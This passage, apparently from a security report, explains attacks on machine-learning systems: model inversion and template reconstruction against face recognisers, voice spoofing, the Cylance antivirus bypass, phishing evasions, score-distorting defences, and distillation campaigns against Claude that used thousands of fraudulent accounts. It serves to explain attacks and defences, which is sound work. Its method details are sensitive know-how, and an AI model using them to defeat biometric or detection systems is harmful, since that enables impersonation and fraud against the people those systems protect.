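where the second network's rating of the picture serves as r. The survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for generator-based attacks in general. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, λ was only 0.01. It can be small because most of what a good generator produces already looks like a face.

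The attack started from five random values of z, took 1,500 steps from each, and kept the result with the highest score. Against the most accurate of the three networks, the separate classifier ranked the right person first for 46 percent of the reconstructions and in its top five for 76 percent. The corresponding figures for the 2015 method were 0 and 1 percent. A generator used without the target model never produced the right person, so the information must have come from the target.

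Partial information about the face helps the attacker a great deal. When the attacker also had a photo with the middle of the face covered, 82 percent of reconstructions succeeded, compared with 34 percent when the generator filled the gap using public data alone. Success fell by more than 20 percentage points when the public photos came from a collection with more people in sunglasses, though rotating and cropping the photos recovered much of the loss.

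Later attacks mostly improved the search. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Plug & Play attack first samples many random faces and keeps those that score highest for the chosen person. It then improves these faces while randomly transforming the images, and finally keeps the reconstructions that still score highly after further random changes. The transformations make it harder for the search to exploit a fragile detail of one image.

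This attack uses gradients, but other methods need only the model's output scores. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), MIRROR uses a genetic algorithm, which takes many queries, while SMILE first trains a surrogate model so that it needs fewer queries later.

### Inverting a model that returns only names

When a classifier returns only a name, the attacker has no score to increase. BREPMI, an attack from 2022, tests generated faces near the current one and moves away from those that the classifier doesn't label as the chosen person. This takes the search towards the middle of the region where the classifier gives that label. Faces there tend to have high scores, even though the attacker can't see the scores.

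Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, instead train a surrogate and invert that. Suitable training images are hard to find. If the attacker simply uses the target to label public photos, some people in the target's private training data are matched with very few photos, because hardly anyone in the public collection looks like them. In one test, only 6 percent of reconstructions from a surrogate trained this way succeeded.

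Their method, LOKT, trains a generator and a surrogate together. The generator produces faces meant to look like particular people, the target model labels them, and the surrogate learns from the labels. The surrogate's feedback then improves the generator, which gradually produces more balanced examples. LOKT raised the success rate in the same test to 42 percent. With several surrogates and a stronger inversion method, the rate reached 94 percent, compared with 74 percent for BREPMI. When the public photos came from a different collection, LOKT succeeded 62 percent of the time and BREPMI 43 percent.

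LOKT needed 12.7 million queries and BREPMI about 18 million. At the rate that Google's image service allowed in 2019, LOKT's queries would take about five days. The attacker would also need every query to go unnoticed, which most people who want a single login can't expect.

### A reconstruction that doesn't look like the person

These success rates come from a second classifier, trained to recognise the same people as the target model. The attack counts as a success if this classifier assigns the reconstruction to the right person. But as the experiments on transfer showed, an image that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

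In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-scored 27 attack set-ups using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model. They gave it each reconstruction alongside four real photos and asked whether the images showed the same person. On pairs of real photos, Gemini output "yes" for 94 percent of the matching pairs and 4 percent of the others.

| Attack and target model | Success by the usual measure | Success according to Gemini |
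|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, ResNet-18 | 91% | 28% |
| Plug & Play, MaxViT | 79% | 30% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | 96% | 34% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18, generator trained on faces in artworks | 73% | 2% |
| LOMMA, VGG-16 | 90% | 80% |

In the first row, the second classifier accepted 95 percent of the reconstructions that Gemini rated as good likenesses and 90 percent of those it rated as bad ones, so it barely distinguished between them. To check whether the classifier accepts almost any face, Ho and colleagues gave it real photos of unrelated people, each paired with a random name from the classifier's list. It assigned fewer than 1 percent of the photos to the paired name.

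Gemini also makes mistakes, although Ho and colleagues report that its answers agreed well with people's. The size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked human judges which of two reconstructions looked more like the person, and the judges chose LOKT's over BREPMI's 64 percent of the time. That result doesn't settle the question for label-only attacks, because people can prefer one reconstruction even if neither is a good likeness.

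A reconstruction that doesn't resemble the person in the photos reveals less about their appearance, but an impersonator can still use it where only software checks the image. These pictures also fooled a second model, though they would fail if a human guard compared them with a passport.

### Climbing towards a match

Researchers who study biometric matchers used a similar search, called hill climbing, long before 2015. In this form of trial and error, the attacker submits a face or fingerprint and reads the score for its similarity to one user's stored template. The attacker then makes a small change and keeps it if the score rises. The attack stops when the score passes the matcher's threshold.

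The attacker chooses changes that resemble the ways real samples differ. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) describes a version for faces. The attacker calculates eigenfaces from a collection of photos. These are patterns of light and dark that can be combined in different amounts to approximate a face. The attacker then takes the photo that gets the highest score and adds or subtracts a little of each eigenface. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attack that still searches among the same kind of patterns.

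For fingerprints, the attacker can start from invented sets of minutiae (the points where ridges end or divide) and modify them. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (2018) explains that the attack exploits the matcher's tolerance. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the matcher must accept some inputs that differ from the stored template.

An accepted input may be a poor copy of the real one. *Cancellable Template Design for Privacy-Preserving EEG Biometric Authentication Systems* (2022) tested a system that identifies people by their brain waves. Hill climbing found inputs that the system accepted, but their similarity to the user's true features was only 0.19, and they stopped working when the system issued the user a new template. The system was designed to produce the same template from many different inputs, which makes poor copies more likely.

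### Calculating the template

An attacker who can see exact scores doesn't need to use hill climbing. Suppose a template has only two numbers, and the matcher reports the squared distance between the stored template and whatever the attacker submits.

| Submitted template | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 |

If the stored template is (a, b), the first row gives a² + b² = 1, and the second gives (a − 1)² + b² = 0.8. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2a − 1 = 0.2, so a is 0.6. The first and third rows give b = 0.8 in the same way. Recovering a template of 512 numbers takes 513 queries.

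Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, compared this calculation with hill climbing on photos of 300 people. The calculation recovered the templates almost exactly. After 4,000 queries, hill climbing had reached an average squared distance of about 0.33 from the templates. This was too far to recover them but close enough to be accepted, because the systems accepted anything closer than about 1 to 1.4, depending on their settings.

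They then considered a matcher that answers only yes or no. The inputs it accepts form a ball with the stored template at its centre. The attacker first submits other people's faces until the system wrongly accepts one. From that point, the attacker picks a random direction and uses binary search to find the edge of the ball. Three points on a circle are enough to locate its centre, and in 512 dimensions it takes 513 points on the ball's surface. At 20 queries per point, that is 10,260 queries, plus those needed to find the first accepted face.

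That first stage takes about 100 attempts on average if the system wrongly accepts 1 percent of strangers, and about 1,000 if it accepts 0.1 percent. An attacker who only wants to log in once could stop there. The attacker uses the other 10,260 queries to recover the template, which can then be used to rebuild the face.

In a follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026), the same researchers reduced the number of queries by using knowledge of real faces. When the system returned scores, about 50 queries were enough if the attacker chose them along the directions in which real templates vary most. This works only if real templates occupy a small part of the 512-dimensional space. When the system answered only yes or no, a face generator reduced the total from about 10,000 queries to 2,000, because the attacker could rule out templates that don't correspond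 to any plausible face.

Encrypting the stored templates does not prevent these attacks, since the system still has to reveal whether a face matches. But the attacker must be able to send lists of numbers straight to the matcher, for example by controlling the sensor, and must have the program that turns photos into templates. Rahimi and colleagues did not test systems that detect suspicious queries. A login that locks after a few failures would stop the yes-or-no attack almost immediately.

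### From a template back to a face

An attacker who obtains a leaked template may not have to query the matcher. Templates can leak from a database, through an insider or in transmission (*LBFTI*, 2026). According to *DiffMI*, companies often store templates unencrypted because they don't consider them sensitive.

Template inversion turns the numbers back into a picture. If F is the program that makes templates and t is the stolen template, the attacker looks for the z that minimises

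distance(F(G(z)), t)

This resembles inverting a classifier, but the attacker tries to match several hundred numbers about one person instead of raising a single score. The person doesn't need to have been in anyone's training data. Some methods search with a generator, as the formula describes. Others, such as Vec2Face, train a network to produce the face directly, according to *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026).

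An image rebuilt from a template should match that template, so a harder test is whether it matches another photo of the person or a template from another program. In their first paper, Rahimi and colleagues tested both. They recovered each template from yes-or-no answers, rebuilt the face with an existing method, and submitted it to matchers that used ArcFace or FaceNet, two widely used programs for making templates. The table shows the share of rebuilt faces that the matchers accepted. The percentages in the column headings are the shares of strangers that each matcher would wrongly accept.

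| Test | From ArcFace, 1% | From ArcFace, 0.1% | From FaceNet, 1% | From FaceNet, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photo, same program | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Different photo, same program | 96.3% | 77.3% | 99.3% | 95% |
| Same photo, different program | 85.3% | 69% | 80.3% | 48.6% |
| Different photo, different program | 80% | 55% | 65% | 33.6% |

The last row is closest to an attack in which someone uses a template stolen from one company to open an account at another. Even at the stricter setting, between a third and just over half of the rebuilt faces got through, compared with one in a thousand strangers' faces. The rebuilt images must therefore contain real information about the person, not just patterns that fool one program. A user can't change their face after a leak, so the damage can last much longer than it would from a stolen password.

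Newer methods aim to work better against programs that the attacker didn't use to rebuild the face. In *CLIP-FTI*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) say that earlier reconstructions had over-smoothed eyes, noses and mouths and worked poorly against other programs. They add facial details using a model trained on images and text, and report that other programs accept the results more often. Results from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the threshold for accepting a match. *From Measurement to Mitigation* sets its threshold at the point where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, but a bank would probably choose a stricter one.

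### Altering your own face or voice

An attacker can also alter their own appearance, without reconstructing the target's face, until the model identifies them as someone else. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues did this in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) by printing coloured patterns on spectacle frames. They had full knowledge of the target networks and searched for colours that raised the networks' score for a chosen person, with extra terms that favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. They fitted each pattern to several photos of the wearer so that it would still work if their pose changed slightly.

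Three people wore the frames in front of a camera. Each tried to pass as one chosen person on each of two networks, one that recognised 10 people and one that recognised 143. In two of the six attempts, the network identified every image as the chosen person. In two others, it did so for about 88 percent of the images, and in the remaining two for only about 16 percent. The wearers stood indoors in controlled lighting, and the networks were classifiers with short lists of people, so the results are weak evidence of how the frames would perform against a modern matcher.

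For voices, the best-known early study is *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, who called their attack FakeBob. Their attacker has a recording of someone other than the target and wants a speaker recognition system to accept it as the target's voice. The system returns a similarity score and a decision but does not reveal its threshold, so FakeBob first estimates the threshold.

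Suppose the original recording scores 0.2 and the system rejects it. The attacker sets a provisional goal of 0.3 and alters the recording until it reaches that score. If the system still rejects it, the attacker raises the goal and alters the recording again. The score of the first accepted recording is roughly the system's threshold. FakeBob finds out how to alter the sound by estimating the slope of the score, in the same way as the score-based attacks on images.

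The attack succeeded in 99 percent of attempts against open-source systems and a commercial one. It also worked when the researchers played the recordings through a loudspeaker. Listeners found it hard to tell the speaker of the altered recording from the speaker of the original, so a recording that the system accepted as the target's voice still sounded to people like someone else's. Ho and colleagues found the same mismatch between model output and human perception in reconstructed faces.

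Both studies are old, and current systems use different models. Rahimi and colleagues list voices and fingerprints as possible extensions of their attacks on face templates. The geometry would be the same for any matcher that compares lists of numbers against a threshold, but they have not yet tested those extensions.

### Between the image and the login

Rahimi and colleagues fed their rebuilt faces to recognition software as image files. A phone or a bank's app uses a camera and may also run a liveness check, which looks for signs of a living person, such as blinking, depth or a turn of the head on request. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers this kind of check, which it calls presentation attack detection. To use a rebuilt face, an attacker would have to show it to the camera as a print, a video or a mask, or bypass the camera and insert the image into the software. The acceptance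 rate of 98 percent or more in the easiest test therefore doesn't measure the chance of getting into someone's account.

Someone wearing printed spectacle frames is a living person who can blink and turn their head, so a check designed to catch photographs wouldn't necessarily stop them. A recording played through a loudspeaker is easier to detect, because a voice system can check for signs of playback or ask the caller to say an unexpected phrase.

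## What have attackers done to systems in use?

The detailed cases come from security researchers, who publish their attacks on commercial products. Criminals rarely explain how they got past a model, so the evidence about them consists mostly of the inputs they leave behind.

### Spam scores in e-mail headers

Proofpoint sells a filter that screens organisations' incoming mail. In 2019, the filter wrote spam scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Researchers at the firm Silent Break Security collected these scores, trained a surrogate on them, and studied it to learn what made a message score well. According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the case's entry in a public list of software flaws, an attacker could use this knowledge to write malicious emails that score well. The vulnerability database AVID (2023) reports that the researchers' emails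 went undetected. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a record in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, classes the attack as an exercise.

The vendor's reply, Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), explains how the scores could reach an outsider. Some customers' filters passed on mail addressed to people who didn't exist. The mail server behind the filter returned such messages to the sender with the scores still in the headers, so the attacker got a score from each returned message.

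Proofpoint argued that the scores were of little use to an attacker. The researchers had modelled an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. Most customers also ran a second spam engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The modelled engine checked only for spam, and other tools checked for malware. Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low".

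The point about the second engine is the strongest, because if each recipient has a slightly different and constantly changing model, scores pooled from many messages don't describe any one model. The point about the interim score is weaker, because a score can predict the final decision without determining it. Frequent rule updates make a surrogate outdated only if they change the scoring it has learned, and new rules might not change most words' scores.

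The severity rating also covers only the leak of the scores. It includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it leaves out any harmful mail that gets through as a result of the leak. MITRE's entry gives no success rate that would show how much mail that might be.

Proofpoint acknowledged that the leak affected every version of the filter. It recommended that customers block mail to non-existent recipients, and said they could remove the scores from the headers without making the product less effective. Customers mainly used the scores to see how the filter had judged their mail.

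### An antivirus model on the attacker's own computer

The researchers who attacked Cylance's antivirus product in 2019 didn't need a surrogate, because anyone who installed the product had a copy of its model.

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the security firm Skylight Cyber, describes the attack. The firm's researchers first learned parts of the design from patent applications and public talks. They then switched on detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). They studied the program's code and found that they could call its scoring component from a small program of their own, which let them score as many files as they liked in private.

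The model converted each file into about 7,000 features and combined them into a single score. A separate mechanism could override the score if the file closely resembled one of a few dozen known groups of programs, some approved and some banned. The researchers first considered disguising malware as an approved program, but the comparison used thousands of features, and some of them were extremely hard to change.

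They found the main model easier to exploit. Many of its features depended on text inside the file, and adding text to a file is simple. They didn't know which text would raise a file's score, but the list of exceptions included a well-known online game. They guessed that Cylance had retrained the main model to accept the game too, and that the model might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign that a file was safe. When they added text from the game to a known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

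The same method worked on all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 percent of a larger sample of 384. The public documents helped the researchers understand the design, and they learned from the logs what to measure, but having the model itself probably helped most.

Some summaries misdescribe the attack. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, another copy of a MITRE record, attributes the success to the second mechanism overriding the first. Skylight reports that it used the exceptions only to choose which text to try, and that the text changed the main model's score, so deleting the exceptions would not have fixed the problem.

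Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first informing Cylance (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass", according to SC Media. It also reported a lower success rate of 50 percent in its own tests.

Cylance released a fix three days after publication. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight wrote that the attack still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

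CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), concluded that the fix should stop the specific text Skylight had used, but that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The original research took skill, but CERT pointed out that unskilled attackers could use the method because they only had to add text to a finished program.

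### What phishers do to their pages

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for signs that criminals were using such methods. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector used several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare pages and find login forms. It sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, these included 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted websites.

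Two of the researchers searched these pages for ones that could be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

The evasions were simple, and phishers have used tricks like them for decades. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other parts of the page on 20. They left the company's name off 16 pages, and on others they stretched the logo, replaced it or put a pattern behind it. Many of these changes stop software from reading the name in the logo, so the detector can't tell which company the page is imitating.

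Testing a page against this detector would also have been slow. The phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's security product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't rule out that attackers used gradients. An attacker could have blurred a logo by guesswork or with an algorithm, and they note that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

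The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare, partly because of how the researchers chose the pages. They examined only pages that the detector scored as uncertain, so they would have missed any it accepted with high confidence, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. They also picked the 100 candidates by eye, so they could have overlooked changes too small to see.

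A later study avoided the first problem by starting from pages already reported as phishing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 such pages between July 2021 and July 2023. They ran the pages through published detectors and reviewed by hand 1,000 failures for each of six detectors.

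For the four detectors that rely on logos, between 35 and 76 percent of failures involved visible differences, such as a missing logo, new colours or added text. Some of these differences may not have been attempts at evasion. For example, outdated logos accounted for 19 percent of one detector's failures.

The other failures involved logos that looked much like the real ones. One detector, Phishpedia, required a similarity score of at least 0.83 for a match. Ji and colleagues examined 206 lookalike logos that Phishpedia had located correctly but failed to match, and 190 of them scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They suggest that such results "could indicate" that attackers deliberately alter logos to score below the threshold while still convincing people.

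Phishers may have tuned their logos to score just below the threshold, but a slightly careless copy of a logo would also score a little too low. Every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and 0.6 to 0.83 is a wide range. For another detector, Ji and colleagues describe scores from 0 to 40 as just below the threshold of 40, but that range includes every score a missed logo could get. Phishers would also have needed a reason to tune their logos against these research detectors or similar ones.

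Attackers can also interfere with the input a model receives rather than with the model itself. Many visual phishing detectors take a screenshot of a page and compare its logo with a list of known ones. Yuan, Rado and colleagues, in *I can't recognize (yet)*, note that some detectors take the screenshot about two seconds after the page opens, while one study found that pages take 7.2 seconds to load on average. They built phishing pages whose logos appeared gradually. When only a quarter of the logo was visible in the screenshot, the detection rate of two leading detectors fell from 100 percent to 0. In a test with 247 people, participants trusted 70 percent of the altered pages.

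The researchers made these pages themselves. They learned that a security company has similar problems in practice, but ordinary slow pages could be causing them.

### A contest that counted queries

Finished phishing pages don't show how many versions the attacker tried. A 2021 contest shows more of the trial and error, because the organisers recorded each team's total queries and submission dates.

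Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that each page looked the same but fooled seven detectors. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and a probability below 0.1 counted as a success, for a maximum of 70 successes. The contest lasted 42 days, and the organisers ranked tied teams by who had made the fewest queries.

Four teams got a perfect result. Apruzzese and colleagues used the organisers' records to compare them.

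| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | By day 42 |

Testing all ten pages once against all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners used fewer queries than five full rounds would take. The fourth-place attack used about 31 times as many queries as theirs.

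The number of queries is a poor measure of the work involved. The winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, who used their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days. If both winners had worked throughout the contest, they would have spent 84 person-days, seven times as many (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight). Nobody knows how many hours any of them worked, but the team with the fewest queries didn't finish first.

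According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the fourth team probably automated its attack, which would have required many queries but little human effort. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction in 2016, so at that price the team's extra 9,662 queries would have cost less than a dollar. Outside the contest, an attacker might pay that to avoid weeks of skilled work.

The winners had planned to copy the models, but they later wrote that they dropped the plan because the leader already had a perfect score with only 343 queries and training a surrogate would have taken too many. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account. The 343-query score appeared on day 41, ten days after the winners' first submission. Seven hours later, the winners submitted nine pages that fooled every detector, so they had probably done much of the work already. They could also have seen since day 12 that they needed fewer than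 608 queries.

The ranking rule gave them a reason to choose a method that needed few queries, whichever score changed their minds. An attacker who can query freely may prefer the method they abandoned.

Expert knowledge also worked better than complicated algorithms in a 2020 malware contest. Contestants had to get 50 malicious programs past several detectors, including one designed partly to anticipate repeated queries from attackers. The winners got all 50 past every detector by hiding each inside another program.

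### Facebook's four layers

Contestants could send a page straight to a detector and read its score, but someone posting spam on Facebook has to get through four layers of checks. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe these checks from the company's experience.

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It can stop an attacker who sends many queries in a short time.
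2. The access layer checks whether the user has a legitimate right to post, and looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen access credentials.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly or connecting with other users in an abnormal pattern.
4. The application layer examines the content for things like nudity and hate speech. It includes the kind of image classifier that researchers usually attack.

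Attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Suppose a spammer has a banned image and a heavily altered version that Facebook accepts, and uses binary search to find the smallest alteration that works. The spammer posts the halfway version from a new account. The image classifier would accept it, but the access layer blocks it because the account looks fake. The spammer wrongly concludes that the image needs more alteration. If the account stays under suspicion, every later version fails too, and the search leads back to the heavily altered image.

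The layers also share information. Facebook may allow fewer actions to an account that looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. After detecting a problem, it can ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. Two identical posts may therefore get different responses.

Professional spammers earn very little from each post, so they have to post a lot, which makes the activity layer hard to avoid. Someone who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it acceptable for the activity layer to miss such people, because few spammers would find the effort worthwhile and the application layer may still catch the content. They explain why probing is difficult but not how often it fails, since they give no figures for how much spam gets through all four layers.

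### Are sophisticated attacks rare, or just hard to recognise?

Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, argued in a 2022 exchange on Twitter that criminals have little use for published attacks on models. Berlin wrote that computing the best change to a file takes little effort, but building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable pattern takes a lot. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Many simpler attacks already got past detectors, so Berlin saw no reason to give the published ones priority.

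Battista Biggio replied that automated searches could still find weaknesses in complex systems, and that fixing them makes attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think Berlin and Biggio were talking about different attackers. Berlin had in mind criminals who reuse one method against thousands of targets, while researchers often study an attacker who carefully targets one.

Researchers have also concentrated on different systems from those attackers target. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 percent used images, and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions. Only 20 percent included experiments on real systems.

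In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies shouldn't pay for models designed to resist these attacks. Such models tend to make more ordinary mistakes. If every attack fools a normal model, and the resistant model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, the resistant model is worth using only if

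loss of accuracy < accuracy of the normal model × share of inputs that are attacks

If a model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the resistant model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the resistant model must be at least 94.99 percent accurate, so it can make almost no extra mistakes.

The formula assumes that a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the required accuracy with one attack in 10,000 inputs falls back to about 94.06 percent. Raff and colleagues recognise that the damage can differ this much, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. They advise banks and governments to take the threat more seriously than other organisations do. But the calculation also requires the share of inputs that are attacks, which a company can't estimate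 well if it doesn't recognise them.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known cases. They concluded that Proofpoint needed no special defence because the attack left other parts of its system intact. For Cylance, whose customers all had its model, they considered a more resistant model one of the few options. Only one of the eight cases was a large theft by criminals using altered inputs. In that case, fraudsters targeted a Chinese government office that used face recognition to approve invoices. They turned stolen photos into deepfakes that responded like a live person, and collected $77 million using the stolen identities.

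That was impersonation. The fraudsters already had photos of people the system would accept, and nothing in the account by Raff and colleagues suggests that they had to learn the model's rule first. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards, mentioned earlier, did learn a model's rule, by watching which loan applications a lender approved.

That fraudster didn't need gradients either. The evidence fits the claim that criminals seldom compute gradients, since simpler methods often work and most attackers can't see a score. But it reveals much less about how often they learn by trial and error. The studies of phishing pages examined only the pages, not any earlier attempts, so they can't show whether a blurred logo was the phisher's first idea or the tenth version they tested.

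## Which defences make the model harder to map?

A model's owner can observe an attacker's trial and error more easily than anyone who studies finished attacks, because every query reaches the owner's servers. The owner also controls what each answer contains, and attackers learn less from answers that give less information.

### Rounding or hiding the score

A lender can make its model harder to map by rounding its scores, which takes almost no effort. In the earlier example, an attacker calculated a loan model's weights from four probabilities of repayment. Rounded to one decimal place, these become 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the same calculation gives weights of 0.81, 0 and 0.81 instead of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3. The attacker would wrongly conclude that card debt doesn't matter, and their copy would approve the applicant's true application, which the lender declines.

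But the attacker can recover most of the lost precision by changing the entries by larger amounts.

| Income, balance, years | True probability | Rounded | Log-odds of the rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.119 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.100 | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0.731 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Raising income by 6 raises the log-odds by about 3.04, so the income weight is 0.51. The other rows give −0.76 for the balance and 0.30 for years at the address. Knowing these weights, the attacker would clear the balance and claim an income of about 3.7, and the lender would approve. The attacker may need a few more queries to find suitable amounts, because a probability rounded to 0 or 1 has no usable log-odds.

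Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers need many more queries to copy a model that hides its scores completely. Hiding the scores has no effect on the 25-query search, though, because that search used only approvals and declines. It also gives little protection to image services, where label-only attacks now often succeed within a few dozen queries.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

An owner can mislead attackers who follow the model's scores by altering the scores rather than removing information from them. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) studies defences that do this without changing the model's decisions.

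These defences alter the margin, which is the score of the model's original top label minus the highest score among the other labels. An attacker who wants any wrong label tries small changes to an image and keeps those that reduce the margin. When the margin falls below zero, the label changes.

A defence called AAA, published in 2022, divides the possible margins into intervals of equal length and reverses the order within each one. In its simplest version, the attacker sees

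displayed margin = 2kτ + τ − true margin

where τ is the length of an interval and k is the number of whole intervals below the true margin. If τ is 1 and a change reduces the true margin from 0.55 to 0.45, the displayed margin rises from 0.45 to 0.55, so the attacker discards a useful change.

An attacker who suspects this can look for changes that raise the displayed margin instead. AAA therefore has a second version in which the displayed margin follows a wave, so it moves with the true margin in some places and against it in others. Fu and colleagues' attack on this version reduces the displayed margin until it stops making progress, then increases the margin until that stops working too, and repeats. The defended model classified 61.7 percent of images correctly under ordinary attacks and 41.5 percent under this one.

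The paper's own method, Dashed Line Defense, divides each interval into narrow bands. In every other band, the displayed margin is high and rises with the true margin, while in the bands between, it is low and falls as the true margin rises. The table applies the method's formulas to an interval of length 1 with ten bands.

| True margin | AAA, simplest version | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
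| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

An attacker who starts at 0.55 and tries to reduce the displayed margin gets to 0.45 and stops, because every later step looks worse. Trying to increase the margin instead doesn't help, because going back to 0.55 looks better than any step forward. Fu and colleagues report that the defence did better than earlier ones on ImageNet photos, even against attackers who adapted to it.

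The protection is limited because the defence never moves the margin by more than τ, so a change that reduces the true margin by more than a whole interval still looks like an improvement. Longer intervals hide larger steps but make the scores less accurate for honest users. Fu and colleagues also state that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks, because it does not change any decisions.

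### What honest users pay for altered answers

Many customers use scores for more than the final decision. A lender might send applications with a probability between 40 and 60 percent to a human reviewer, or charge riskier borrowers more interest. Distorted scores would send the wrong applications to the reviewer and misprice some loans.

To hinder a label-only attacker, the owner has to make some decisions wrong. Suppose the lender gives a random tenth of its applicants the wrong answer. The attacker can partly overcome this by asking each question three times, as in the earlier example, but the lender makes 1,000 extra mistakes for every 10,000 honest applicants.

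Some defences add random noise to the input before the model processes it. The noise can also change the model's decisions, and Fu and colleagues note that one such method, RND, made the model less accurate on ordinary images. Noise does the least damage if it can change decisions only for inputs close to the decision boundary, but decisions about honest applicants with borderline cases would still depend partly on luck.

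### Why limits on each account fail

In the O'Reilly article, Hall proposed limiting how many rapid predictions one user can get, slowing the answers, and requiring extra authentication. These measures work well against someone with a single account. LOKT, the face-reconstruction attack described earlier, needed 12.7 million queries. If a service took one second to answer each query and handled one at a time per account, the attack would take 147 days with one account and three and a half hours with 1,000 accounts.

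A limit on queries per account must be high enough for honest users, so its strength depends on how much it costs to open another account. A verified identity costs more than an e-mail address, which is almost free, but the fraudster who studied a digital lender's approvals still used 30 SIM cards.

The best evidence about attacks with many accounts comes from AI companies whose competitors have tried to copy their language models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies also distil their own models legitimately, to make cheaper versions. These competitors wanted the target's abilities, such as programming, and did not map a decision boundary. But like anyone extracting a classifier, they had to make a very large number of queries without being stopped.

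In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

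The campaigns grew after Anthropic published this report in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. On the busiest day, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

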